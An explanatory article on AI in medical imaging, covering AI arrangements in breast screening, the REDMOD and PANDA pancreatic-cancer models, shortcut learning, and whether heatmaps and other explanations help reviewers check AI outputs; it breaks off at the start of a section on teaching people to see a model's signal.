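Screening programmes have divided the reading of mammograms between AI and radiologists in several ways. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* summarises the results of the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which replaced one of the usual two radiologists with AI. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, AI looked for cancers that two radiologists had missed. MASAI used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes a fourth arrangement, in which no radiologist reads the mammograms that AI classifies as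 low risk. An abstract on cancer.fr gives the detailed results of this approach.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Women recalled | Radiologists' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of two radiologists | 4% more | 4% fewer | One initial reading instead of two |
| AI checks after two radiologists | 7% more | 0.28 percentage points more | Extra review of 7.4% of cases in routine use |
| AI chooses between one and two radiologists | 29% more | 2.2% instead of 2.0% (interim result) | 44% less |
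| AI alone clears low-risk cases | 15% more | 15% more | 64% less |

The programmes used different software and screened different women, so readers can't use the table to rank the arrangements. Adding AI after two radiologists is the safest choice for detection, because it can only add cases for review. In the study of that arrangement, AI led to 70 extra recalls and the detection of 24 extra cancers, so about one in three of the extra women recalled had cancer. However, this arrangement doesn't save work, and saving work is the main reason many programmes want AI.

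When AI acts as a separate reader, radiologists may trust it too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a panel of radiologists discussed every mammogram that at least one reader had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the panel recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, but 22% of those recalled had cancer. The recalls therefore found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone, and about 10 per 1,000 flagged by the AI alone.

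One explanation is that the radiologists distrusted the AI. The AI may also have responded to signs that they could barely see, in which case they recalled only the women whose mammograms looked suspicious to them too. Longer follow-up will show how many of the other women the AI flagged had cancer.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found similar scepticism that proved useful. Four radiologists reviewed marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on mammograms from 220 women. The odds that they would correct a mistake were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling them whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist raised the share of mistakes they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI had read the mammograms first (80.8%) than when a radiologist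 had (85.0%), because the AI had raised more false alarms than the reviewers could correct. Tardy works for the company that makes the AI.

Sorting mammograms by risk also changes how often radiologists expect to find cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that readers are more likely to miss a cancer when cancers are rarer. If AI removes half of the mammograms and those contain almost no cancers, the share with cancer among the rest rises from about 0.4% to 0.8%, which might make readers slightly more alert. In MASAI, however, radiologists still read the low-risk mammograms, where cancer was rarer than usual, and about nine in ten mammograms had only one reader. The trial's good overall result suggests that any loss of alertness on the low-risk mammograms was smaller than the gains elsewhere.

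If AI alone clears the low-risk mammograms, nobody can notice a cancer it misses. That cancer may be found only through symptoms or at the next screening, so interval cancers are a more important test of this arrangement than the number of cancers found at the original screening.

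## Medical findings that no radiologist can see

REDMOD, a model from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, estimates the risk of pancreatic cancer from CT scans on which the pancreas appears normal, sometimes more than two years before doctors diagnose the disease. Radiologists therefore cannot check its estimate by looking at the scan, as an experienced radiologist can when an AI marks a loop in a blood vessel as an aneurysm and the radiologist rejects the mark.

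An early warning could be valuable because pancreatic cancer rarely causes symptoms until late. More than 85% of patients are diagnosed after the cancer has spread, and fewer than 15% of those patients survive five years, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026).

### A signal spread across the organ

A CT scan is a grid of numbers that record how strongly each small block of the body absorbs X-rays. Texture features describe how these numbers vary from block to block. Suppose one row of blocks has the values 100, 104, 100, 104 and another has 100, 100, 104, 104. Both rows have the same average and contain the same values, so a measure that ignores position can't tell them apart. A wavelet filter can, because it separates fine variation from coarse. In its simplest form it takes the numbers in pairs,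 a and b:

coarse = (a + b) ÷ 2

fine = (a − b) ÷ 2

The first row gives coarse values of 102 and 102 and fine values of −2 and −2. The second row gives coarse values of 100 and 104 and fine values of 0 and 0. Applying the filter again to the coarse values picks out broader patterns.

REDMOD's software outlines the pancreas, calculates 968 features and uses 40 of them to produce a risk score, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. Ninety percent of those 40 features come from wavelet-filtered images.

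A difference too small to see at any one spot can be measurable if it runs through the whole organ. Suppose the fine variation averages 10.0 units in healthy tissue and 10.5 in tissue that will develop a cancer, while single measurements typically differ from the average by 8 units. That noise hides the half-unit difference in any single measurement, but the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements. With 10,000 of them, which no radiologist can average by eye, the error is 8 ÷ 100 = 0.08 units, small enough for the half-unit difference to stand out clearly.

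But averaging doesn't remove the differences between people. If some healthy people have a natural average of 10.5, the model will confuse them with future patients no matter how many blocks it measures. A slight difference between two scanners can also add up across the organ, just as a sign of disease does.

### REDMOD against two radiologists

The main results are in *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Gut* in April. The test set had 63 scans from people who later developed pancreatic cancer and 430 from people who did not. The scans from the first group were taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis, and radiologists had originally found nothing suspicious on them.

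REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the future patients, a median of 475 days before their diagnosis. Two radiologists who reviewed the scans for the study identified 38.9%. On scans from more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68.0% and the radiologists identified 23.0%, though this comparison rests on few cases. REDMOD's specificity was 81.1%, so it also flagged nearly one in five of the people who stayed free of the disease.

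*AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that the radiologists had higher specificity than REDMOD in some comparisons, so some of REDMOD's advantage may come from flagging more people. Sensitivity alone can't settle this, since a reader who marked 39% of all scans at random would also find about 39% of the cancers. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that both radiologists were only three years past residency, so more experienced readers might have done better.

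A fairer summary of REDMOD is its AUC of 0.82. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen future patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review by Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026), reports that two earlier models of this kind had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.91. AUC doesn't depend on how rare the disease is, so REDMOD's lower figure probably reflects a different choice of scans or a different design. The gap is a reason to be careful with the earlier results.

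### What a flag means

The test set had a far higher proportion of future cancers than a doctor would encounter in practice. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people at three levels of risk.

| Share who will develop the cancer | True flags | False flags | PPV | Risk for people without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 1,871 | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 219 | 1,833 | 10.7% | 1.0% |
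| 13%, as in the test set | 933 | 1,649 | 36% | 4.7% |

At a base rate of 1%, about 26 healthy people are flagged for every future patient who is flagged. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 75.2% to 93.1%, so the positive predictive value could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

The 3% row is closer to the intended use. Mayo wants to try REDMOD on people with newly developed diabetes and other warning signs, because this cancer can disturb blood sugar before it causes other symptoms. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) suggests that a flag might raise a patient's three-year risk from 3% to between 12% and 15%. At 73% sensitivity, that would require a specificity of about 83% to 87%, somewhat higher than REDMOD achieved in the main test.

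A low positive predictive value (PPV) doesn't by itself rule out a screening test. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) cites PPVs of 4.4% for mammography and 3.8% for low-dose CT for lung cancer. Those programmes work because further tests can usually show within weeks whether a suspicious spot is cancer.

### PANDA: flags that a second test can confirm

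Cao and colleagues developed PANDA, which looks for existing pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken without contrast dye, an injected liquid that makes tumours easier to distinguish from healthy tissue. Radiologists rarely try to diagnose pancreatic tumours without the dye.

To train PANDA, a radiologist outlined tumours on scans taken with dye, and software transferred the outlines to scans of the same patients taken without dye. PANDA could then learn from tumours that were hard to see in the scans it was given but visible in the scans with dye. On 291 test scans without dye, its sensitivity for the main type of pancreatic cancer was 34 percentage points higher than the average of 33 readers. When the readers later saw PANDA's outlines and probabilities, their sensitivity rose by 20.5 percentage points. Unlike a single score for the whole organ, an outline shows readers where to look.

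In a test on the records of 16,420 hospital patients, PANDA found 42 of the 44 who had this cancer, with a PPV of 56%. Cao and colleagues expect an improved version to have a PPV of about 10% in the general population, where about 13 adults in 100,000 have the cancer. It would produce about 100 false flags for every 11 true ones.

PANDA's expected PPV is close to REDMOD's in the 3% group, but a clear follow-up test lowers the probability of cancer much more after a PANDA flag than after a REDMOD flag. Suppose a scan with dye detects 95% of existing tumours. If it finds nothing after a PANDA flag, the probability of cancer falls from 10% to about 0.6%. After a REDMOD flag, there may be no tumour to find yet. If follow-up tests could detect only 20% of the cancers at that stage (an invented figure), a clear result would lower the probability only from 10.7% to 8.7%.

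A hospital in Ningbo, China, has used PANDA since November 2024 on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Wang reports in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* that PANDA analysed more than 180,000 scans and raised about 1,400 alerts, and that doctors judged about 300 of these to need follow-up. They found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. The two dozen cancers amount to about 2% of the alerts and 8% of the cases followed up. The doctors' review of the images greatly reduced the number of patients who needed more tests, but nobody can be sure that the 1,100 dismissed alerts were all false until enough time has passed for any missed cancers to appear.

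Ajit Goenka, the radiologist who leads the REDMOD work, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo might have gone through fear and invasive tests only to learn they were healthy. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show how many of the 300 had invasive tests. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in California, thought some of the tumours in Cao and colleagues' study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. If so, PANDA may be most useful in hospitals without specialists. The Ningbo hospital has also not had enough staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up.

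### What a doctor can do after a REDMOD flag

Goenka acknowledges that there is no standard procedure for resolving a REDMOD flag. He suggests closer surveillance, molecular imaging (scans that use a tracer to show activity in tissue) or endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a probe down the throat and can take a tissue sample with a needle.

Doctors need to know where to insert a biopsy needle, and REDMOD gives no location. Its developers had it assess the whole pancreas because the training scans showed no visible lesion to use as ground truth for a smaller area. Mayo is studying whether the signal is strongest where the tumour later appears. *Risk prediction of pancreatic cancer using AI analysis of pancreatic subregions* had earlier tried to predict which part of the organ would develop a tumour, but it used only 108 scans, a third of them from before diagnosis. Until such a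 method works, a sample without cancer may only mean that the needle missed the tumour. Sampling can also cause bleeding or inflammation of the pancreas, and in the 3% group about eight healthy people would face that risk for every person who later develops cancer.

Surveillance spreads the tests over time, which exposes people to repeated radiation and to months or years of worry, and a fast-growing cancer can still appear between two scans. It also takes a long time to show whether the flag was right. Of the 219 future patients in the whole REDMOD study, 40% were diagnosed within a year of the scan, 35% in the second year and 25% later, according to BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*. If patients in the 3% group followed the same pattern, a flagged person whose tests stayed clear for a year would still have a risk of nearly 7%. After two clear years, the risk would be about 3%, the same as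 before the flag.

If REDMOD flags a patient again on a new scan, the second flag mostly confirms that the model is consistent and does little to show that the first flag was right. When patients had more than one scan, the model gave the same result 90% to 92% of the time. BMJ Group presents this as a sign that the changes reliably indicate later disease, but a harmless peculiarity of someone's pancreas would also still be there six months later.

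A doctor can also wait for symptoms, which spares healthy people the tests but gives up the early warning the model was meant to provide. Removing the pancreas as a precaution would be hard to justify when nearly nine in ten people the model flags aren't developing cancer.

Whether to test or wait depends on how much an early diagnosis helps. With 8.4 false flags for each true one, testing everyone flagged is worthwhile only if it benefits a future patient more than 8.4 times as much as it harms a healthy person. If the tests find just one in five of the cancers, the benefit to each patient whose cancer they find must be about 42 times the harm. The benefit of early treatment for this cancer might well be that large, but Khan and colleagues found no study showing that using AI had led to earlier-stage diagnoses, more operations to remove tumours or longer survival.

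The image gives the doctor little help in deciding which flags to believe. Independent evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a blood test or unexplained weight loss. But in a group that doctors selected because of diabetes and weight loss, the 3% base rate already accounts for both. Mukherjee and colleagues name automation bias as a risk of using REDMOD, and a doctor trying to resist it would have few grounds for disagreeing with any particular score.

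### The AI-PACED trial

Mayo has begun enrolling patients in AI-PACED, a trial of REDMOD. Participants must be aged 50 to 85, have developed diabetes in the previous 180 days and score at least 3 on ENDPAC, a risk score that combines age, weight change and blood sugar, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer*.

Patients choose one of three groups, according to the National Cancer Institute. The first has blood tests and CT scans with dye at the start, after six months and after a year. The second has only the blood tests, and the third has neither. Researchers will follow the medical records of all three groups for up to 36 months. The trial will measure how many cancers doctors find at a potentially curable stage, how many false alarms the AI and the radiologists raise, and what further procedures those alarms lead to. It will also compare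 how soon the AI and routine radiology reports lead to a diagnosis.

The planned enrolment is only 100 people, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer*. At a risk of 3%, about three of them would develop the cancer, and perhaps only one would be in the group that has scans. The trial therefore can't measure REDMOD's sensitivity with any precision. It can show whether people keep coming back for scans and give a first idea of the burden of false alarms. If a third of the participants choose scans, the first round should produce about six false alarms. Because participants pick their own group, those who choose scans may differ in health from those who don't.

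### When the hidden signal is the wrong one

A model that detects patterns people can't see may be responding to something other than disease. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Judy Gichoya, Imon Banerjee and colleagues showed that models could predict patients' recorded race from medical images, which radiologists can't do. On X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Differences in body size, breast density and disease did not explain the result. The models could still predict race after the researchers filtered X-rays so heavily that people couldn't recognise them as X-rays.

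A model that can detect race in a medical image could use it as a shortcut. Suppose doctors have diagnosed a disease less often in one group because its members had less access to care. A model trained on those diagnoses could learn to give the group lower scores, and a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice. William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that some of the racial signal in chest X-rays came from how hospitals had taken and processed the images. Adjusting for those technical differences reduced a bias in the model's missed diagnoses. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* the same year that methods for removing such shortcuts made models fair on data like the training data, but often not at new hospitals.

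The best-known case of a model relying on which hospital an image came from involves pneumonia. In a 2018 *PLOS Medicine* paper, John Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect it on chest X-rays from two sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one source and about 1% from the other. A similar model could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking images by source alone would have given an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. The pneumonia model scored 0.93 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.82 on images from a third. The drop disappeared when the researchers gave both sources the same share of pneumonia.

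Pancreatic models have had similar trouble with unfamiliar data. Khan and colleagues describe one that predicts the cancer from diagnosis codes in medical records. Its AUC was 0.88 in Denmark but fell to 0.71 when researchers transferred it between Danish and US veterans' records, and they had to retrain it. For scans, *From radiomics to transformers in pancreatic cancer detection and prognosis* lists differences between scanners and scanning protocols as a cause of lower accuracy. Cao and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts in PANDA by choosing patients and healthy people whose scans had similar settings, such as slice thickness and radiation dose.

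No published evidence shows that REDMOD relies on a shortcut, but its tests have not ruled one out. Its developers tested it on two outside collections of scans, where it correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 people and 87.5% of 80. Since everyone in those collections was free of the cancer, the results don't show whether the model can identify people at other hospitals who will later develop it. The developers also acknowledge that their patients were not ethnically diverse.

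Age could account for part of the signal. BMJ Group describes the two groups in the study as matched by age, yet gives their average ages as 69 for the future patients and 64 for the others. The pancreas changes with age, so a model could raise its score by recognising an older organ. If ages in both groups had a standard deviation of ten years, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.64. REDMOD's AUC was 0.82, so age can't explain the whole result, but doctors already know a patient's age and would learn nothing from that part of the score. A more convincing test would compare future patients with healthy people of the same ages from the same new hospitals and scanners.

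## What explanations let a reviewer check

REDMOD gives a doctor a risk score for a pancreas that looks normal, so the doctor can see nothing in the scan to check the score against. Developers often suggest adding an explanation, such as a picture of the areas that influenced the score. An explanation helps oversight if the reviewer can use it to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but it makes mistakes harder to catch if it only makes the reviewer more confident in both.

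The likelihood ratio measures how much a convincing explanation should raise a reviewer's confidence in an alarm. Suppose reviewers find the explanation convincing for 90% of true alarms and 80% of false ones. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. A reviewer who treats a convincing explanation as strong confirmation will be far too confident, because it raises the probability that an alarm is true from 50% to only 53%.

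### The verifiability argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make an answer easier to verify. Its main example is a maze. If an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit, a person must either solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because the maze may have a good route that the AI didn't draw.

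A reviewer can check a route by following it, but most explanations are less useful. Software that classifies film reviews might highlight the words that influenced its answer, such as praise for the special effects. Those words make "positive" look reasonable even if the critic goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this "plausible but wrong". An AI can also give the right answer with a bad explanation, which may lead a person to reject the answer.

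Fok and Weld's table of earlier experiments has 29 entries. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the five successes involved mazes and written questions, not sensor data.

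If a person can see a drawn route but not the walls, the route does not help them, however accurate it is. A reviewer whose AI works on hundreds of spectral bands is in much the same position. A useful explanation has to connect the AI's output to something the reviewer can check, such as a visible object or a laboratory measurement.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what drives the model's output. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps a person verify the answer. For example, a valid route is useful however the AI found it. But a reviewer who can't verify the answer can only judge the model's reasons, and an unfaithful explanation would then be seriously misleading.

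### How a heatmap is computed

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. One of the most common methods is Grad-CAM. Image-recognition networks contain feature maps, which are coarse grids showing how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM first measures how much the output score would change if the values in a feature map rose slightly:

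weight of a feature map = average over the grid of (change in score ÷ small change in value)

It then combines the maps:

heat at a place = sum over all feature maps of (weight × value at that place), or zero if the sum is negative

Suppose a network has two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2.

| Place | Value in map 1 | Value in map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
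| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |

Software enlarges this grid to the size of the image and lays it over it, so the reviewer sees a bright patch at the top left. The patch doesn't show what pattern map 1 responds to. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about heatmaps in general, which show where the important areas are but not which features in them mattered. In a methane scene, a bright patch over a warehouse would look the same whether the model had responded to gas above the roof or to the roof itself. A model that measures texture throughout an organ, as REDMOD does, might produce a heatmap that covers the whole organ.

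### Whether heatmaps mark the lesion

Researchers can test a heatmap on images in which radiologists have outlined the disease. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, did this with 3,064 MRI images of brain tumours. Their network identified the tumour type correctly in 93.6% of images, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 27%. For pituitary tumours the figure was 7%, although the network classified about 95% of them correctly.

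A heatmap that pointed away from the tumour could have been wrong, or it could have accurately shown that the network was using a bad method. Earlier research had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset without using the tumour, partly from which slice of the brain the image shows. Akter and colleagues also trained a version of the network to give more consistent maps when an image was flipped or cropped. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, but the maps did better on one test of faithfulness to the network, worse on another and the same on a third.

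Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested three networks on 1,345 mammogram views that contained cancer. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. Dense tissue can hide cancers, so the maps were less reliable where radiologists most need help. The gap was partly because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of calcium specks, which all the methods tested located less well. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to about 8, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

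Jaheen also replaced each cancer in the image with a copy of the surrounding tissue and measured how far each network's score dropped. The scores dropped less in dense breasts, so the networks were relying less on the cancer there. Some of the misplaced heat therefore probably came from what the networks relied on, not from a fault in the heatmap method.

### Whether heatmaps reflect the model

Researchers have questioned whether heatmaps are faithful to the model since at least 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some barely changed after they randomised what the model had learned. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that various methods ranked as most important and retrained the model. Many methods did no better than a random ranking. Grad-CAM did better in Jaheen's version of the 2018 check. The gap between dense and other breasts disappeared once the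 networks had random weights, so the maps evidently depended on what the networks had learned.

A common test, called deletion, first removes the parts of the image that the heatmap marks as most important and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied it to seven heatmap methods on breast MRI and found that the results depended heavily on how they removed those parts. When they blacked out parts of the image, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, where lower is better. When they left the image unchanged and excluded those parts from the network's calculation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. A black square is an unfamiliar input that can disrupt the network, which probably hid most of the difference between Grad-CAM and random order.

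Methods that all highlighted the tumour also differed considerably in faithfulness, so a radiologist can't judge faithfulness by eye. The network was right only 57% of the time, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes another weakness of deletion tests in satellite imaging. If removing a few pixels hardly changes the prediction, the test can't separate good maps from bad ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the same two explanations can rank differently under different published definitions of faithfulness. A reviewer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim to have tested its heatmaps for faithfulness unless the vendor explains how it tested them.

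### Heatmaps and verdicts in radiography

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested how heatmaps affect people's decisions. The participants, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, each received three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand from a set of 21. They judged whether an image showed an injury or other abnormality, saw a heatmap and judged again. They then saw the AI's yes-or-no verdict with its percentage confidence and gave a final answer. The researchers deliberately used an AI that had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

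| Participants | AI's verdict | Accuracy without AI | After heatmap | After verdict | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| All | Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% | +13.0 points |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |

When the AI was right, all of the improvement came after people saw its verdict, but when it was wrong, most of the harm came after they saw the heatmap. The heatmap therefore did not help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. On examinations that showed an abnormality, the heatmap alone significantly lowered accuracy. The confidence figure did not protect against errors either, since the AI missed one abnormality with 99.3% confidence.

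The rise when the AI was right was statistically significant, but Rainey and colleagues don't report that the fall was. People also saw the heatmap before the verdict, so they had to guess whether a bright area marked an injury or just a place the AI had looked. A clinical tool would normally show both together. No group saw the verdict without the heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmap changed how people used the verdict. Many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, which may be why their unaided accuracy was close to guessing.

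Heatmaps seem to help more when they point to something a doctor can recognise. *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* reports that eye doctors, especially inexperienced ones, detected a fungal infection better when AI advice came with explanations than when it came alone. The doctors were looking at microscope images of the cornea, where fungal threads are often visible. The heatmap could lead them to evidence they could judge for themselves, as expected from the verifiability argument.

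*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a model for diabetic eye disease that works similarly. It scores small patches of a retinal photograph, and the display draws up to 12 boxes around the patches that contributed most. The researchers warned the six doctors in their study that boxes also appeared on healthy eyes that the model had wrongly flagged. A box alone is therefore poor evidence of disease, but a doctor can look inside it for signs of bleeding.

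### Importance scores for bands and instruments

An explanation can score the importance of each band in a spectrum or each channel in a set of plant instruments. One method blanks out a band or channel and measures how far the output falls. Another calculates Shapley values by adding the bands or channels one at a time, in many different orders, and averaging how much each one changes the output.

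Overlapping measurements make these scores hard to interpret. Suppose two thermometers on a pump always agree, and a model can detect overheating from either. One model might use only thermometer A, and its explanation would attribute its predictions entirely to A. Another, just as accurate, might use only B. Both explanations would be faithful, and both would send a technician to the right pump, where a portable thermometer could confirm whether it was overheating. But an operator would be wrong to conclude that B was unimportant because the first model did not use it.

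Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Illusion of Explainability*, using a model that identifies crops from ten satellite bands. They trained it twice with the same code, data and settings. The two versions were equally accurate, but tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic changed their Shapley rankings, so their top five bands differed by one. They then trained new models on only the five highest-ranked or five lowest-ranked bands. The scores below measure how well the predicted crop areas overlapped the true ones. A model with all ten bands scored 0.911.

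| Bands used for the new models | Ranking from run A | Ranking from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest-ranked | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| Five lowest-ranked | 0.905 | 0.898 |

The bands that run A ranked least important gave better results than those it ranked most important. Yet both runs' rankings had passed the usual checks: the top bands included red and infrared bands that experts associate with vegetation, and hiding the top bands quickly lowered the original model's confidence. Three combinations of the ten bands carried 98.4% of the variation, so many sets of five would do almost equally well. When the researchers used all 18 crop types instead of seven, neither set was significantly better.

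The experiment shows that a ranking of bands can look scientifically sensible without identifying what the task requires, although it was about choosing bands and no reviewers took part. For a methane detector, high scores for the bands where methane absorbs light could come from methane or from a road that absorbs in the same bands.

Hyperspectral models use many more bands, and researchers test rankings of those bands in a similar way. *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) replaces a fifth of the bands at a time with their average values, starting with those ranked most important, and records how the model's confidence changes. A steep fall shows that the model depended on those bands, but confidence could fall just as steeply if the model had been confident in a wrong answer.

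*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) is one attempt to make radar target recognition easier to interpret. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images from radio echoes, and metal edges and corners often appear as bright points. Highlighting those points could help an analyst who knows what pattern a certain vehicle should make, but it would be little help to an air-defence crew that sees only a symbol.

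### Similar past cases

Software can also search an archive for the cases most like the current one and show what happened in them. A reviewer who can't perceive the signal can still understand, for example, that technicians opened ten pumps with a similar vibration pattern and found a worn bearing in eight. Unlike a heatmap, these outcomes give the reviewer ground truth about the earlier cases.

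The number of matching cases can easily mislead, however. Suppose an archive holds equal numbers of scans from people who later developed pancreatic cancer and people who didn't. Of the 20 scans most similar to a new patient's, 15 came from people who later developed the cancer. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. In a group with a 3% base rate, the patient's risk would be about 8.5%, rather than the 75% a doctor might infer from the count. A display should adjust for the base rate before showing a doctor the result.

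The model usually also determines which past cases count as similar. If it confuses a certain kind of road with methane, it may retrieve confirmed plumes as the closest matches to the road, and the mistake will look well supported because those plumes were real. An analyst could catch this by comparing ordinary photographs of the sites. Fok and Weld's table includes one experiment with similar images and another with typical examples. Neither gave a clear sign that the examples helped people more than the AI's answer and confidence alone.

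### Generated images that change the answer

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose an AI flags a retinal photograph for diabetic eye disease. An image generator alters the photograph until the AI classifies it as healthy, and the altered version lacks two tiny red dots. An eye doctor can return to the original and judge whether the dots are bleeding or specks of dust. If the only change is that the whole picture is slightly brighter, the doctor has good reason to distrust the flag.

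Unlike a heatmap, the comparison shows the doctor what changed as well as where. But *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) points out that several changes are usually possible, each suggesting a different reason for the answer. Removing the dots and brightening the picture might each change the answer, and the doctor may see only one of them. Participants in the user study *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) had trouble when several things changed at once, because they couldn't tell which change had mattered. Even so, 20 of them found counterfactuals useful for understanding the AI in general.

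Recent tests focus on the images themselves. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, seven eye doctors and four AI researchers had up to 20 seconds to pick a generated retinal photograph out of three. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists compared tissue images with altered versions and ticked the features they saw in each. These tests can show that the images look real and that the changes match known signs of disease, but they don't measure whether doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes. A very realistic image could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

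### Comparing a spectrum with laboratory data

People can't see methane's absorption, but they can compare two curves on a chart. Laboratories have measured how strongly methane absorbs each wavelength, so software can plot the expected pattern beside the measured one. Only the amount of gas is adjustable, and a single amount has to fit every band:

amount of gas = sum of (expected × measured) ÷ sum of (expected²)

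Here "expected" is how much one unit of methane dims a band, and "measured" is how much darker the suspect patch is than similar ground nearby. The figures in this example are invented.

| Band | Expected from one unit of methane | Measured over a plume | Measured over a road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2.1% | 1% |
| B | 4% | 7.8% | 8% |
| C | 2% | 4.1% | 7% |
| D | 0% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Best-fitting amount | | 2.0 units | 2.2 units |

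The gas estimates for the plume and the road are almost the same, so a map of them would show two equally bright spots, but a reviewer can use the chart to tell them apart. Two units of methane should dim bands A to D by 2%, 8%, 4% and 0%. The plume matches this pattern closely, while the road is much too dark in bands C and D.

Comparing the measured curve with the laboratory curve comes closer to the maze with visible walls than any heatmap does. The laboratory curve doesn't depend on the satellite or the model, and a reviewer can learn to read the chart without understanding the network. But the measured curve still comes from the satellite, so a calibration fault could distort it, and noise may completely hide the pattern of a weak plume.

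The chart is also less useful if software has already applied the same test, as NASA's methane detector does. The curves will then look good for nearly every alert, true or false, so a reviewer needs a different kind of evidence, such as wind direction or a pipeline in the photograph.

This approach needs a known physical law. A mass balance can serve the same purpose for a storage tank, but nobody has a laboratory curve for tissue that will develop cancer in two years.

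### Teaching people to see a model's signal

Where no physical law is available, people might still learn to see what a model has found. Delavari and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina. Trained models can tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, but eye doctors can't. The task has little medical use, but it is a good test because the correct answer is easy to obtain.

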